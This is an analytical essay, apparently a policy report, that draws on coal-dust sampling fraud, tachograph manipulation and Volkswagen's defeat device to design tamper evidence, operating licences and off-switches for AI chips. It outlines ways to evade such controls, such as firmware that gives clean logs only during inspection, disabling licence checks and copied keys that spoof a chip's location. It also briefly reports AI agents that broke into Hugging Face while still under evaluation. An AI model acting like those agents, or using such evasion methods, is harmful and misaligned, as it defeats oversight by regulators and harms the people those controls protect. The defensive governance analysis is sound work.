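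### White circles on coal-dust filters

Coal dust causes black lung disease, so American law limits the dust in a mine's air. For decades, mining companies took most of the air samples themselves. A miner wore a small pump that drew air through a filter in a sealed plastic cassette, and the company mailed the cassette to a government laboratory, which weighed the dust to determine how much was in the air. Controlling dust requires extra workers and slows production, so a company saved money if its filters held less dust than they should have.

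In February 1989 a laboratory technician noticed a sharp white circle in the middle of a dust filter from Peabody Coal. Robert Thaxton, a government specialist, had produced similar circles six years earlier by blowing air backwards through filter cassettes, which removes dust. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator, began examining every mine's filters. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Health Violations Cost Coal Company* reported that Peabody pleaded guilty to tampering with samples and paid a $500,000 fine, the maximum for three misdemeanours.

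MSHA then treated the white circle as a sign of tampering wherever it appeared. In April and June 1991 it issued about 4,700 citations to about 847 mines and proposed penalties of $6.5 million, according to Doyle and Holen (1995), in *In re*, the majority decision of the commission that hears mine-safety disputes. That is about $1,400 a citation. (The appeals court later wrote of over 5,000 citations and over 500 mines.)

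Many mines contested the citations, and a judge ruled that MSHA had to show that the mines had altered the filters deliberately. A hearing on what caused the circles took 47 days. The mines' experts showed that a circle could form if someone stepped on the pump's hose, dropped the cassette or snapped its two halves together. One expert twice dropped a 31-pound toolbox on a hose in the courtroom, and each time a white circle appeared on the filter. Government inspectors had also sent in filters with white circles, and an investigation found no misconduct by them.

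MSHA's best evidence was a drop in white circles after March 1990, when the agency announced that it would reject any filter that had one. The circles had appeared on about 6.5% of samples before the announcement, and they appeared on fewer than 1% afterwards. If innocent causes had produced circles on a steady 1% of samples all along, they would account for only about 15% of the earlier circles, and tampering would account for the rest. But cassettes made before 1990 were more prone to the marks, and the circles on the inspectors' own filters declined at about the same rate.

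### One mine with marks on 43% of its samples

The judge next tried the case of a single mine, Urling No. 1 in Pennsylvania, owned by Keystone Coal Mining. Before late March 1990, 74 of its 173 samples (43%) had white circles, compared with about 6% at other mines. Afterwards, one of 552 did. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the judge accepted that the drop was sharp, but staff had learned of the investigation in February, so fear of discovery did not explain why they would have waited until late March to stop. He also considered that the employee who handled the pumps most roughly was away for a month that spring, and that 60% of the cassettes with white circles were manufactured on four consecutive working days.

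The judge also believed the employees, who denied tampering. Only two of them had much opportunity to tamper, and he thought they had little motive because neither paid the company's penalties or worked for its production managers. He dismissed the citations in 1994. The commission upheld his decisions in 1995, and a federal appeals court did so in 1998, more than nine years after the technician noticed the first circle.

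None of the decisions established that the mines were honest. The same judge recognised that many other operators and their agents had pleaded guilty to tampering. Broderick's *Order of Dismissal* describes one of those cases, in which two employees of a sampling contractor went to prison and the contractor had admitted to blowing air on filters many times. The government had a confession as well as a mark in that case, but at Urling it had only the mark, the statistics and some testimony that staff had talked about what blowing into a filter might do.

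In *Secretary of Labor v. Keystone Coal Mining Corp* (Sentelle, 1998), the appeals court warned of "a false sense of security that comes from the use of numbers". MSHA had argued that tampering was the most likely explanation for the circles. The court replied that this did not require the judge to presume tampering from every circle, and that he could reasonably find the case against Urling unproven.

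MSHA also failed to prove a comparison that could have been strong evidence of tampering. Urling sent in separate samples for measuring quartz, collected by the same staff with the same equipment, but had nothing to gain from making them lighter. MSHA claimed that none of these had white circles, compared with 44% of the ordinary samples. If so, rough handling would be an unlikely cause of the circles. But the laboratory had destroyed the quartz filters during analysis without photographing them, and MSHA did not call the people who had examined them as witnesses, so the judge gave the claim no weight.

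### How a regulator could close the gap

A developer accused of opening servers would defend itself much as the mines did. Its lawyers might bump a server tray in court until the seal lifted, or blame a bad batch of seals. The regulator should therefore test the seals before issuing any, for example by heating, shaking and dropping sealed trays and photographing the results. If 3,000 roughly handled seals never showed a certain kind of damage, the regulator could be 95% confident that such handling causes that damage less than once in 1,000 times. The regulator should also keep the disturbed seals and some undisturbed ones from the same batch, so that the developer's experts can examine both.

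The wording of the rule, which forbade mines to "alter the weight" of a cassette, matters just as much. Marks (1995), dissenting from the commission's decision in *In re*, argued that a mine could break this rule without meaning to, and that intent should affect only the size of the penalty. On that reading, MSHA would have needed to show only that a filter lost dust while the mine had it, and the judge had already found that white circles meant lost dust.

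A chip rule could create two offences along these lines. Having an opened enclosure with no repair record would be a violation whatever the reason, and deliberately altering a chip would be a much more serious one. Suppose the first carried a fine of $50,000 per chip. If one intact seal in 1,000 looked disturbed, an honest developer with 100,000 chips could owe up to $5 million, unless the rule excused wear that the regulator's tests had reproduced. In the running example, inspectors who examined every chip and recognised 30% of the 20,000 altered ones would find 6,000, and the fines would total $300 million. That is well below the assumed gain of $1 billion, so the regulator would have to prove intent to impose a penalty large enough to deter tampering.

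A regulator can also write a presumption into its rules. Sentelle compared the dust case with a regulation on railway tank cars. If an inspector finds a loose cap on a tank car, the regulation presumes that the shipper didn't inspect the car properly, and the shipper then has to produce evidence of another cause. The court had upheld that presumption because a properly tightened cap should not work loose on a journey. It said it might well have upheld a presumption about dust filters too, if MSHA had adopted one through formal rulemaking and justified it well. However, the tank-car rule didn't require intent, and the court found it more troubling to presume a deliberate act. A presumption that somebody opened a chip's enclosure would therefore be easier to defend than a presumption that the developer meant to falsify its records.

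### Cheating that left no mark

Dust tests may have been falsified more often by misusing the pump than by blowing on the filter. *Dust, Deception and Death* (Harris and Dunlop, 1999) describes a newspaper investigation that interviewed 255 working and retired miners, 234 of whom said that they, or others they had watched, routinely falsified dust tests. They switched the pump off early, hung it in clean air or left it in a lunch bucket. The filter still accurately recorded what had passed through it, so examining the cassette could not reveal that the air came from the wrong place.

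In 1997, at about half of the country's underground coal mines, at least 15% of the samples from working areas were almost free of dust, which experts considered implausible. MSHA had ignored samples like these for more than 20 years. It had the evidence it needed to choose mines for surprise visits, but began them only after the reporters started asking questions.

Hundreds of people knew about the cheating, and most kept quiet. Some miners said managers had threatened to fire them for running the pumps properly. Many others took part because they believed an honest test would close the mine. Twenty-five former owners or managers admitted to cheating and said they would otherwise have been at a disadvantage to competitors. Staff at an AI company might likewise keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares, so involving more people in a scheme doesn't always make it more likely to be exposed.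 Tests tended to be more accurate at unionised mines, which suggests that protecting employees helps prevent cheating.

Inspections were not always reliable either. Harris and Dunlop report that 11 inspectors had been convicted of taking bribes since 1992, and hundreds of miners said they rushed to fix dust controls when a supervisor called from the surface to warn that an inspector had arrived.

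Rep. Nick Rahall called for a tamper-proof sampling device the day after MSHA announced the first citations (Office of Rep. Nick Rahall, *Rahall Says Coal Dust Sampling Fraud Depicts Need*, 1991). Since 2016, mines have had to give the most exposed miners electronic monitors that show dust levels during the shift. These monitors make it harder to tamper with a filter afterwards, but one in the wrong place still gives a false reading. Federal officials have accused one coal company of running a monitor outside in clean air in October 2020.

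In 2018, federal prosecutors charged officials of Armstrong Coal in Kentucky with conspiring to evade the sampling rules (Louisville Public Media, 2018), and several pleaded guilty. HuffPost observed that such prosecutions appear rare given how widespread miners say the fraud is.

### Tachographs in European trucks

Truck drivers in the European Union may normally drive up to nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. A tachograph records when the vehicle moves and who is driving. Hiding two hours of driving may let a driver finish a delivery the same day, and a company that does this regularly can charge less than its competitors.

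The digital tachograph, compulsory in new trucks since 2006, is probably the closest existing equivalent to the monitors proposed for AI chips. A sealed sensor on the gearbox sends protected signals to a recorder in the cab, which signs the data that officials download. Approved workshops inspect the equipment and replace the seals at least every two years. Police and transport officials also check trucks at the roadside.

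Some drivers and companies interfered with the tachograph's gearbox sensor so that a moving truck appeared to be parked. The recorder then put a valid signature on a false entry. The EU responded by requiring new recorders, from October 2012, to compare the gearbox sensor's readings with a second, independent source of information about movement. The "smart" tachograph, required in new trucks from June 2019, also records the truck's position by satellite at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. If the gearbox sensor shows nine hours of rest but the truck is 500 kilometres from where it stopped, an official knows that the record is false without finding out how the driver tampered with the sensor.

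Smart tachographs can also radio officials as the truck drives past, reporting events such as sensor faults, power cuts and attempted security breaches. EU law doesn't allow this message to trigger an automatic fine, so officials use it only to decide which trucks to stop. A chip regulator could use failed attestation in the same way. A second version of the smart tachograph, fitted in new trucks since August 2023, records border crossings automatically and is designed to check that satellite signals are genuine. Companies that work across borders had to replace their older recorders by August 2025.

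The EU's tachograph regulation of 2014 also makes cheating easier to prove. It bans trucks from carrying any device that could be used to falsify the records, so an official who finds one doesn't have to show that anybody switched it on. Breaking a seal for a permitted reason, such as an emergency, requires a written explanation. Fines vary between countries, but EU law treats falsification as one of the most serious offences, and a trucking company can lose its licence for it.

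National governments report the offences they detect to the European Commission every two years. These counts don't reliably show whether the newer recorders have reduced cheating, because they rise both when manipulation becomes more common and when officials get better at finding it.

### Measurements the firm does not control

In all three industries, the best evidence of cheating came from outside the monitor. Some of these checks were much more direct than others.

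| Monitor | Independent check | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test of a car | Instruments on the exhaust during ordinary driving | The amount of pollution, which is what the rule limits |
| Coal-dust sample | X-rays of miners' lungs | Exposure over many years, but not on a particular day |
| Gearbox sensor in a truck | Satellite positions | That the truck moved, but not who drove it |
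| Log on an AI chip | The building's electricity use | That the chips were busy, but not what they computed |

A chip regulator has no check as good as the road test. The engineers in West Virginia used their own instruments to measure the regulated gas directly, from cars that anyone could buy. Nobody outside an AI company can directly measure the operations in a training run, and if the developer never releases the model, outsiders have no product to test.

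A monitor made by someone other than the chip's manufacturer would come closer. Petrie and Aarne think the network card, which carries data between a chip and the rest of the cluster, is the most promising part for a third party to modify. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, so a card that recorded this traffic could show that a chip was in use when it was reported idle. The card would still be in the developer's building, so it would need its own seal.

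Volkswagen's software also shows why these measurements have to cover ordinary operation. It fully applied the emissions controls whenever it detected test conditions, so a surprise test would have made no difference if the procedure had stayed the same. Altered logging firmware might likewise produce accurate logs whenever an inspector ran a standard check. The regulator would learn more by comparing the previous month's logs with network traffic and electricity records from the same period, when the firmware had no test to detect.

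### How AI developers differ

MSHA received samples from 2,677 mines during its investigation, whereas only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs. A chip regulator could station permanent inspectors at each of these companies. But inspectors who spend years with one company may grow too close to it, and the bribes in the coal industry are a reason to rotate them. With so few companies, it would also be harder to estimate how often seals are damaged at an honest firm.

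Identical hardware partly makes up for this. The mines could blame their white circles on differences in humidity, equipment and type of coal. A developer whose AI chips are the same model, in similar racks and at similar temperatures, has fewer excuses, especially if damaged seals are common on the chips that ran one job and rare on the rest. But identical hardware also lets a developer exploit one firmware flaw on every chip, much as Volkswagen used the same software in millions of cars.

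Time is a bigger problem, because the hidden training run needs only 145 days. Volkswagen kept up its denials for more than three times that long after the road tests, and the dust citations took seven years to reach a final ruling. An AI developer could also gain much more from tampering than a coal mine or a trucking company could.

### The cases nobody caught

Known cases can't show how often tampering succeeds, because successful tampering rarely becomes known. If regulators have caught ten firms, they may have caught 90% of those that tampered and missed about one, or caught 10% and missed 90.

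Past convictions also overrepresent the methods that are easiest to detect. White circles on coal mine dust filters led to thousands of citations, but the laboratory could not tell when a sampling pump had been hung in clean air. A chip regulator that studied only convictions would train its inspectors to recognise the clumsiest methods.

The interviews with miners avoid part of this problem because they did not start from convictions. About 92% of those interviewed described routine cheating. They were not a random sample, and many had black lung and reason to be angry with their employers. But the former owners and managers who described cheating were admitting their own misconduct, which makes their accounts harder to dismiss. A chip regulator could survey data-centre staff confidentially, including people who have left the industry, and might learn of methods its inspectors have never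 seen.

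## When tampering must be prevented and not only revealed

With some AI violations, a regulator might find every broken seal and still be unable to undo what the training run had produced. In other industries, regulators who discovered cheating could at least end the violation. After they exposed Volkswagen's cheating, the company could buy back its cars, and a mine that had faked its dust samples could clean its air, though neither remedy healed damaged lungs.

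### Harm that no penalty can reverse

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on Yoshua Bengio's website, argues that penalties after the fact may not be enough on their own, because an AI catastrophe could be so far-reaching that enforcement would no longer matter. It therefore goes well beyond tamper evidence and asks that nobody be able to bypass a chip's checks, even with highly sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the chip permanently inoperable.

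The deterrence condition misses this problem because it compares the developer's gain with the developer's own losses and leaves out harm to everyone else. A penalty can also deter almost every firm and still fail. Suppose that ten developers are each able to attempt a catastrophic run, and that fear of punishment cuts the chance that any one of them tries to 1% a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attempt is

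1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

For a rule about late paperwork, that would be an excellent record.

O'Gara and colleagues add that developers who suspect their rivals of breaking the rules may all speed up, so competitors as well as the regulator must trust the protection. They suggest layering several defences, including some that delete data or deactivate the hardware.

How much this argument supports prevention depends on when the harm would begin. If the danger comes from releasing a model, a regulator that discovers the run soon after it ends may still be able to block the release. The regulator doesn't have that time if the danger begins as soon as the developer starts using the model. For example, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still under evaluation at OpenAI.

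### Finding out sooner

A regulator that relies on tamper evidence can discover tampering before a run is over. In the running example, suppose inspectors examine one randomly chosen chip every day and recognise 30% of the altered chips they examine. They have a 90% chance of discovering the scheme by day 38, when the run has performed about 2.6 × 10^25 of its 10^26 operations. By day 75, about halfway through the run, the chance is 99%.

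A law requiring developers to declare large runs before they start would also help. Passing 10^25 operations without a declaration would be a violation, and the hidden run would reach that point after about 15 days. The developer would ignore this requirement, but the regulator could act on the violation much earlier.

Early discovery is useful only if someone can then stop the run. A domestic regulator could ask a court for an emergency order and, if the firm defied it, have the building's electricity cut off, which would prevent the harm without any special hardware. But a firm that had stopped trying to hide the run could move all 100,000 chips to it and pass the threshold in 29 days, or in about ten if the chips were three times as fast. A regulator that relies on early discovery should therefore make sure in advance that it can get such an order within days.

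### Weights that a thief can copy

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Once a thief has copied it, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to steal data, whereas evading a licensing rule could require altering thousands. Random inspections are almost useless against an attack on one chip. Inspectors would have to examine 90,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 to have a 90% chance of picking the single altered one, and finding it would not undo the theft of model weights.

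The developer usually wants to prevent this theft as much as the regulator does. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a draft standard for protecting models from state-backed attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion. It calls for tamper protection around a chip's processing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted while the chip works on them. It also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. At one megabit a second, for example, copying 2 terabytes would take about six months.

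Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially for this purpose, so a regulator may be able to use protection that developers have already paid for. However, the regulator would have to check who can switch the protection off, because an enclosure that keeps out foreign spies does not restrain a developer who holds the codes to disarm it.

### Rules about future training

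An operating licence, a digital file that works like a temporary password, can hold a developer to a limit that it later decides to break openly. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that lets a chip do a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows until it receives another. The chip accepts a licence only if the provider has signed it, it names that chip, and its number is higher than the last licence's. The owner therefore cannot forge a licence, share it between chips or use it twice. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

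If each licence lasted 30 days, the 20,000 chips in the example would need five licences each to finish the hidden run. A regulator that found altered chips in the first month could refuse to renew the licences, and the run would stop at about 2 × 10^25 operations. But a firm that can falsify a chip's log may also be able to disable its licence check, so the check needs stronger protection than a seal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat a firmware check at a single point of failure. It proposes building many independent copies of the off-switch into the chip's circuits.

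A built-in limit could also slow a firm down without anyone revoking its licence. Petrie and Aarne give the example of chips that halt a workload at 10^26 operations and make the developer wait three months before continuing from the results. Reaching 10^27 operations would then take at least 30 months.

### Chips that change hands

A thief or smuggler has no licence to lose and will not let inspectors in. Even a lawful sale can move a chip to a country where the original regulator has no power. The new holder may not care whether the seal looks intact, so the regulator can no longer rely on tamper evidence alone.

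Location checks can reveal some of these transfers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. As with other attestation, an owner who copied the chip's key could reply from somewhere else.

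The check does not stop anyone from using the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports this kind of check, stresses that a chip would keep working normally even after someone moved it. That makes the check easier for owners to accept, but it also means a thief could use a stolen chip.

An operating licence would limit how long a thief could use stolen chips. Someone who stole the 20,000 chips with a year left on their licences could still finish the 145-day run, but with 90 days left they would complete only 62% of it. The CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers suggests starting with firmware updates that add an early form of operating licence to chips exported to places where diversion is likely.

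### How a chip responds to tampering

An automatic response needs a sensor that detects the intrusion, a reaction that the attacker cannot undo, and a power supply that the attacker cannot unplug.

Tamper sensors can use radio as well as the fine conductive mesh found in a bank's cryptographic module. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) builds on a system that monitors an entire server with a pair of antennas inside the case. Inserting even a needle less than a millimetre thick changes the signal between them. The paper adds a surface that reflects the radio waves in unpredictable ways, which makes it harder for an attacker to imitate the normal signal. Petrie and Aarne also list sensors for lasers, radiation, temperature and abnormal voltages. They suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that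 an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one.

The reactions differ most in whether anyone can use the chip again.

| Reaction | Effect | Can the chip return to service? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the secret key | The chip can no longer sign reports or decrypt data that needs the key | Possibly, with a new key | The chip may still be able to do arithmetic |
| Refuse to start | The chip stays off after its next start-up check | Depends on the design | A chip that is already running may continue |
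| Set one-way fuses | The circuits change permanently | No | Designers must build the fuses in from the beginning |
| Release a destructive voltage or heat | The circuits burn out | No | A false alarm destroys a working chip |

Erasing a key can disable a chip if the key protects something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy of the firmware, which an attacker could then use on every chip of that type. Leaked firmware would not restore a chip disabled by a permanent change to its circuits.

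The sensors also have to work while the chip is unplugged in a warehouse or a lorry. The flexHEG memo suggests batteries, and also a circuit that needs electricity to hold back the destructive reaction, so that losing power sets it off. This would defeat a thief who waited for the battery to run down, but it would also destroy the chip of an honest owner who forgot about the battery.

### AMD's tamper-resistant devices

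Some of this technology is close to commercial use. AMD's security bulletin *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (September 2026) concerns an attack on an older family of chips through the back of the silicon. AMD replied that the chips' protections did not assume an attacker with such access, and advised customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

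In November, AMD announced Versal TR, a line of chips with some built-in protection against physical attacks. According to the press release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a second piece of silicon with sensors covers the entire back of the main chip. If someone removes or tampers with this layer, the device will not start. Other detectors monitor for sudden voltage changes that can make a start-up check pass when it should fail.

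These are not large training chips. The fastest performs up to 369 trillion simple integer operations a second, less than a fifth of the figure Petrie and Aarne give for an H100. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, says the intended customers work in defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so outsiders can't yet test how well the protection works.

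A device like this might be more useful for monitoring a training chip than as the training chip itself. Versal devices contain programmable logic, which Petrie and Aarne consider a good option for a monitoring processor because outsiders can audit its configuration. In principle, a protected device on the network could hold the signing key and the log while an ordinary chip does the training computations.

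### What the time estimates measure

The published estimates seem to show that tamper evidence is quick and stronger protection is slow, but they measure different things.

| Work | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre chips (Petrie and Aarne) | 2 to 10 person-years | Labour |
| Designing an open monitoring processor (Petrie and Aarne) | 10 to 40 person-years | Labour |
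| Making chip hardware secure enough for governance (Aarne, Fist and Withers) | 18 months to 4 years | Duration of work at leading firms |
| Replacing unprotected chips in frontier development (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Time from the start of the manufacturer's work |

In theory, ten people could do ten person-years of work in one year. Aarne, Fist and Withers do not express their estimate in staff numbers, so dividing one figure by the other would not show how much more effort prevention takes. Their estimate also covers both tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. Petrie and Aarne's lower figure covers existing methods such as seals, locks and cameras, which a regulator could add to data centres already running. Petrie and Aarne aim for a design ready to deploy within one to three years.

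The deterrence condition depends most on what a developer would have to spend to defeat the finished protection on each chip, and none of these estimates gives that figure. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably compromise even the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. A regulator should pay for hostile testing before assuming that the more expensive hardware is much harder to defeat.

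### Repairs and false alarms

Legitimate repairs are a nuisance when they break a seal, but they could be ruinous if opening an enclosure destroyed the chips inside. At the repair rate assumed earlier, technicians would open about 4,200 of the developer's 12,500 trays a year, which would destroy about 29,000 working chips. The enclosure therefore needs a way for an authorised technician to disarm it. The disarming code then becomes a target, because a developer that obtained it could open every tray without destroying the chips.

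Suppose each tray has ten sensors, any of which can trigger the response, and each sensor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. About 1% of trays, or 125 across the fleet, would then have a false alarm each year. If every false alarm destroyed eight chips worth $30,000 each, the developer would lose $30 million a year.

False alarms would do more harm by destroying hardware than by interrupting training. A declared run on 20,000 chips would have about ten false alarms in 145 days, compared with roughly 1,250 interruptions from ordinary faults if it failed as often as Meta's Llama 3 run. But if a cooling failure overheated the whole building and set off the tamper response in every tray, replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, twice the largest European fine in the running example. Few developers would accept that risk for the sake of a reporting rule.

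A false alarm does much less harm if it only erases keys. The chips would survive, and a technician could inspect the tray and load new keys.

### Who controls the off-switch

A tamper sensor responds to events inside one enclosure, whereas a remote off-switch or licence lets whoever controls it disable chips that nobody has tampered with. NVIDIA's *no backdoors no kill switches no spyware* argues that such switches create single points of failure. It cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s so that government agencies could listen to encrypted calls. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it never came into wide use. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to oppose features that might put off foreign customers, but its objection doesn't depend on that. If hospitals relied on the developer's 100,000 chips, anyone who gained control of the licence system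 could cut off their service.

In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman objects that if American officials could track and disable exported chips, other countries would have to accept an enormous transfer of power to the United States. Those countries might buy chips elsewhere instead, and a regulator would then be unable to disable the chips or detect tampering with them.

Splitting control reduces the danger. If five bodies each hold a key and a licence needs signatures from any three, a thief with two keys cannot issue a licence, and two hostile officials cannot stop the other three bodies from issuing one. Petrie and Aarne also consider guaranteeing every owner a slower level of performance that nobody can revoke. That would protect owners from a complete shutdown, but if someone later found a flaw in the guaranteed mode, the regulator could not force owners to fix it. Longer licences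 give owners more time to challenge a refusal, but they also give a thief or a cheating developer more time to compute.

Lennart Heim, who studies computing power in AI policy, raised more general cautions in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024). These mechanisms inherit the weaknesses of any rule based on computing power, including that better algorithms tend to achieve the same results with fewer operations. Chips sold without the mechanism also stay in use, and attackers may find ways around it on chips that have it. Heim advises policymakers to work out what assurance they need before choosing a hardware feature, since another measure might provide it more easily.

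### Combining the two standards

A regulator can set different standards for different parts of a chip. The hardware that stores the secret key and the log is small and produces little heat, so designers could put it in a tamper-responsive enclosure and use an ordinary seal for the rest of the tray. The enclosure would erase the key if the developer broke into it. The chip could still compute after that, but it could no longer sign its reports.

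This arrangement would also reveal tampering much faster than seals alone. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each chip send a frequent signal that all is well, and investigating any chip that misses one. If the 20,000 altered chips lost their keys on the first day of the hidden run, a regulator that expected daily signals would know by the second day. The regulator would still need the other checks, because an attack through a firmware flaw would not set off the tamper response.

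Chips that leave the country could face stricter requirements. Aarne, Fist and Withers propose that the US government tie export permission to a chip's security features, with tougher standards for riskier destinations. A chip that stayed with a domestic developer might need a new licence only once a year, while an exported one might need one every month. An inspector should check a chip and shorten its licence before it is resold, because switching on a security feature after the sale doesn't help if the previous owner has already disabled it. Stolen chips never go through that check, so the domestic licence must be short enough to limit what a thief could do with them.

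For the most dangerous training runs, the regulator could require a separate cluster in which tampering disables the chips. If that cluster held 20,000 chips, the developer would need responsive enclosures on 2,500 trays instead of 12,500, and a false alarm could destroy at most a fifth of its fleet. The other 80,000 chips would still need seals, logs and inspections, since the developer could try to do a dangerous run on them instead.
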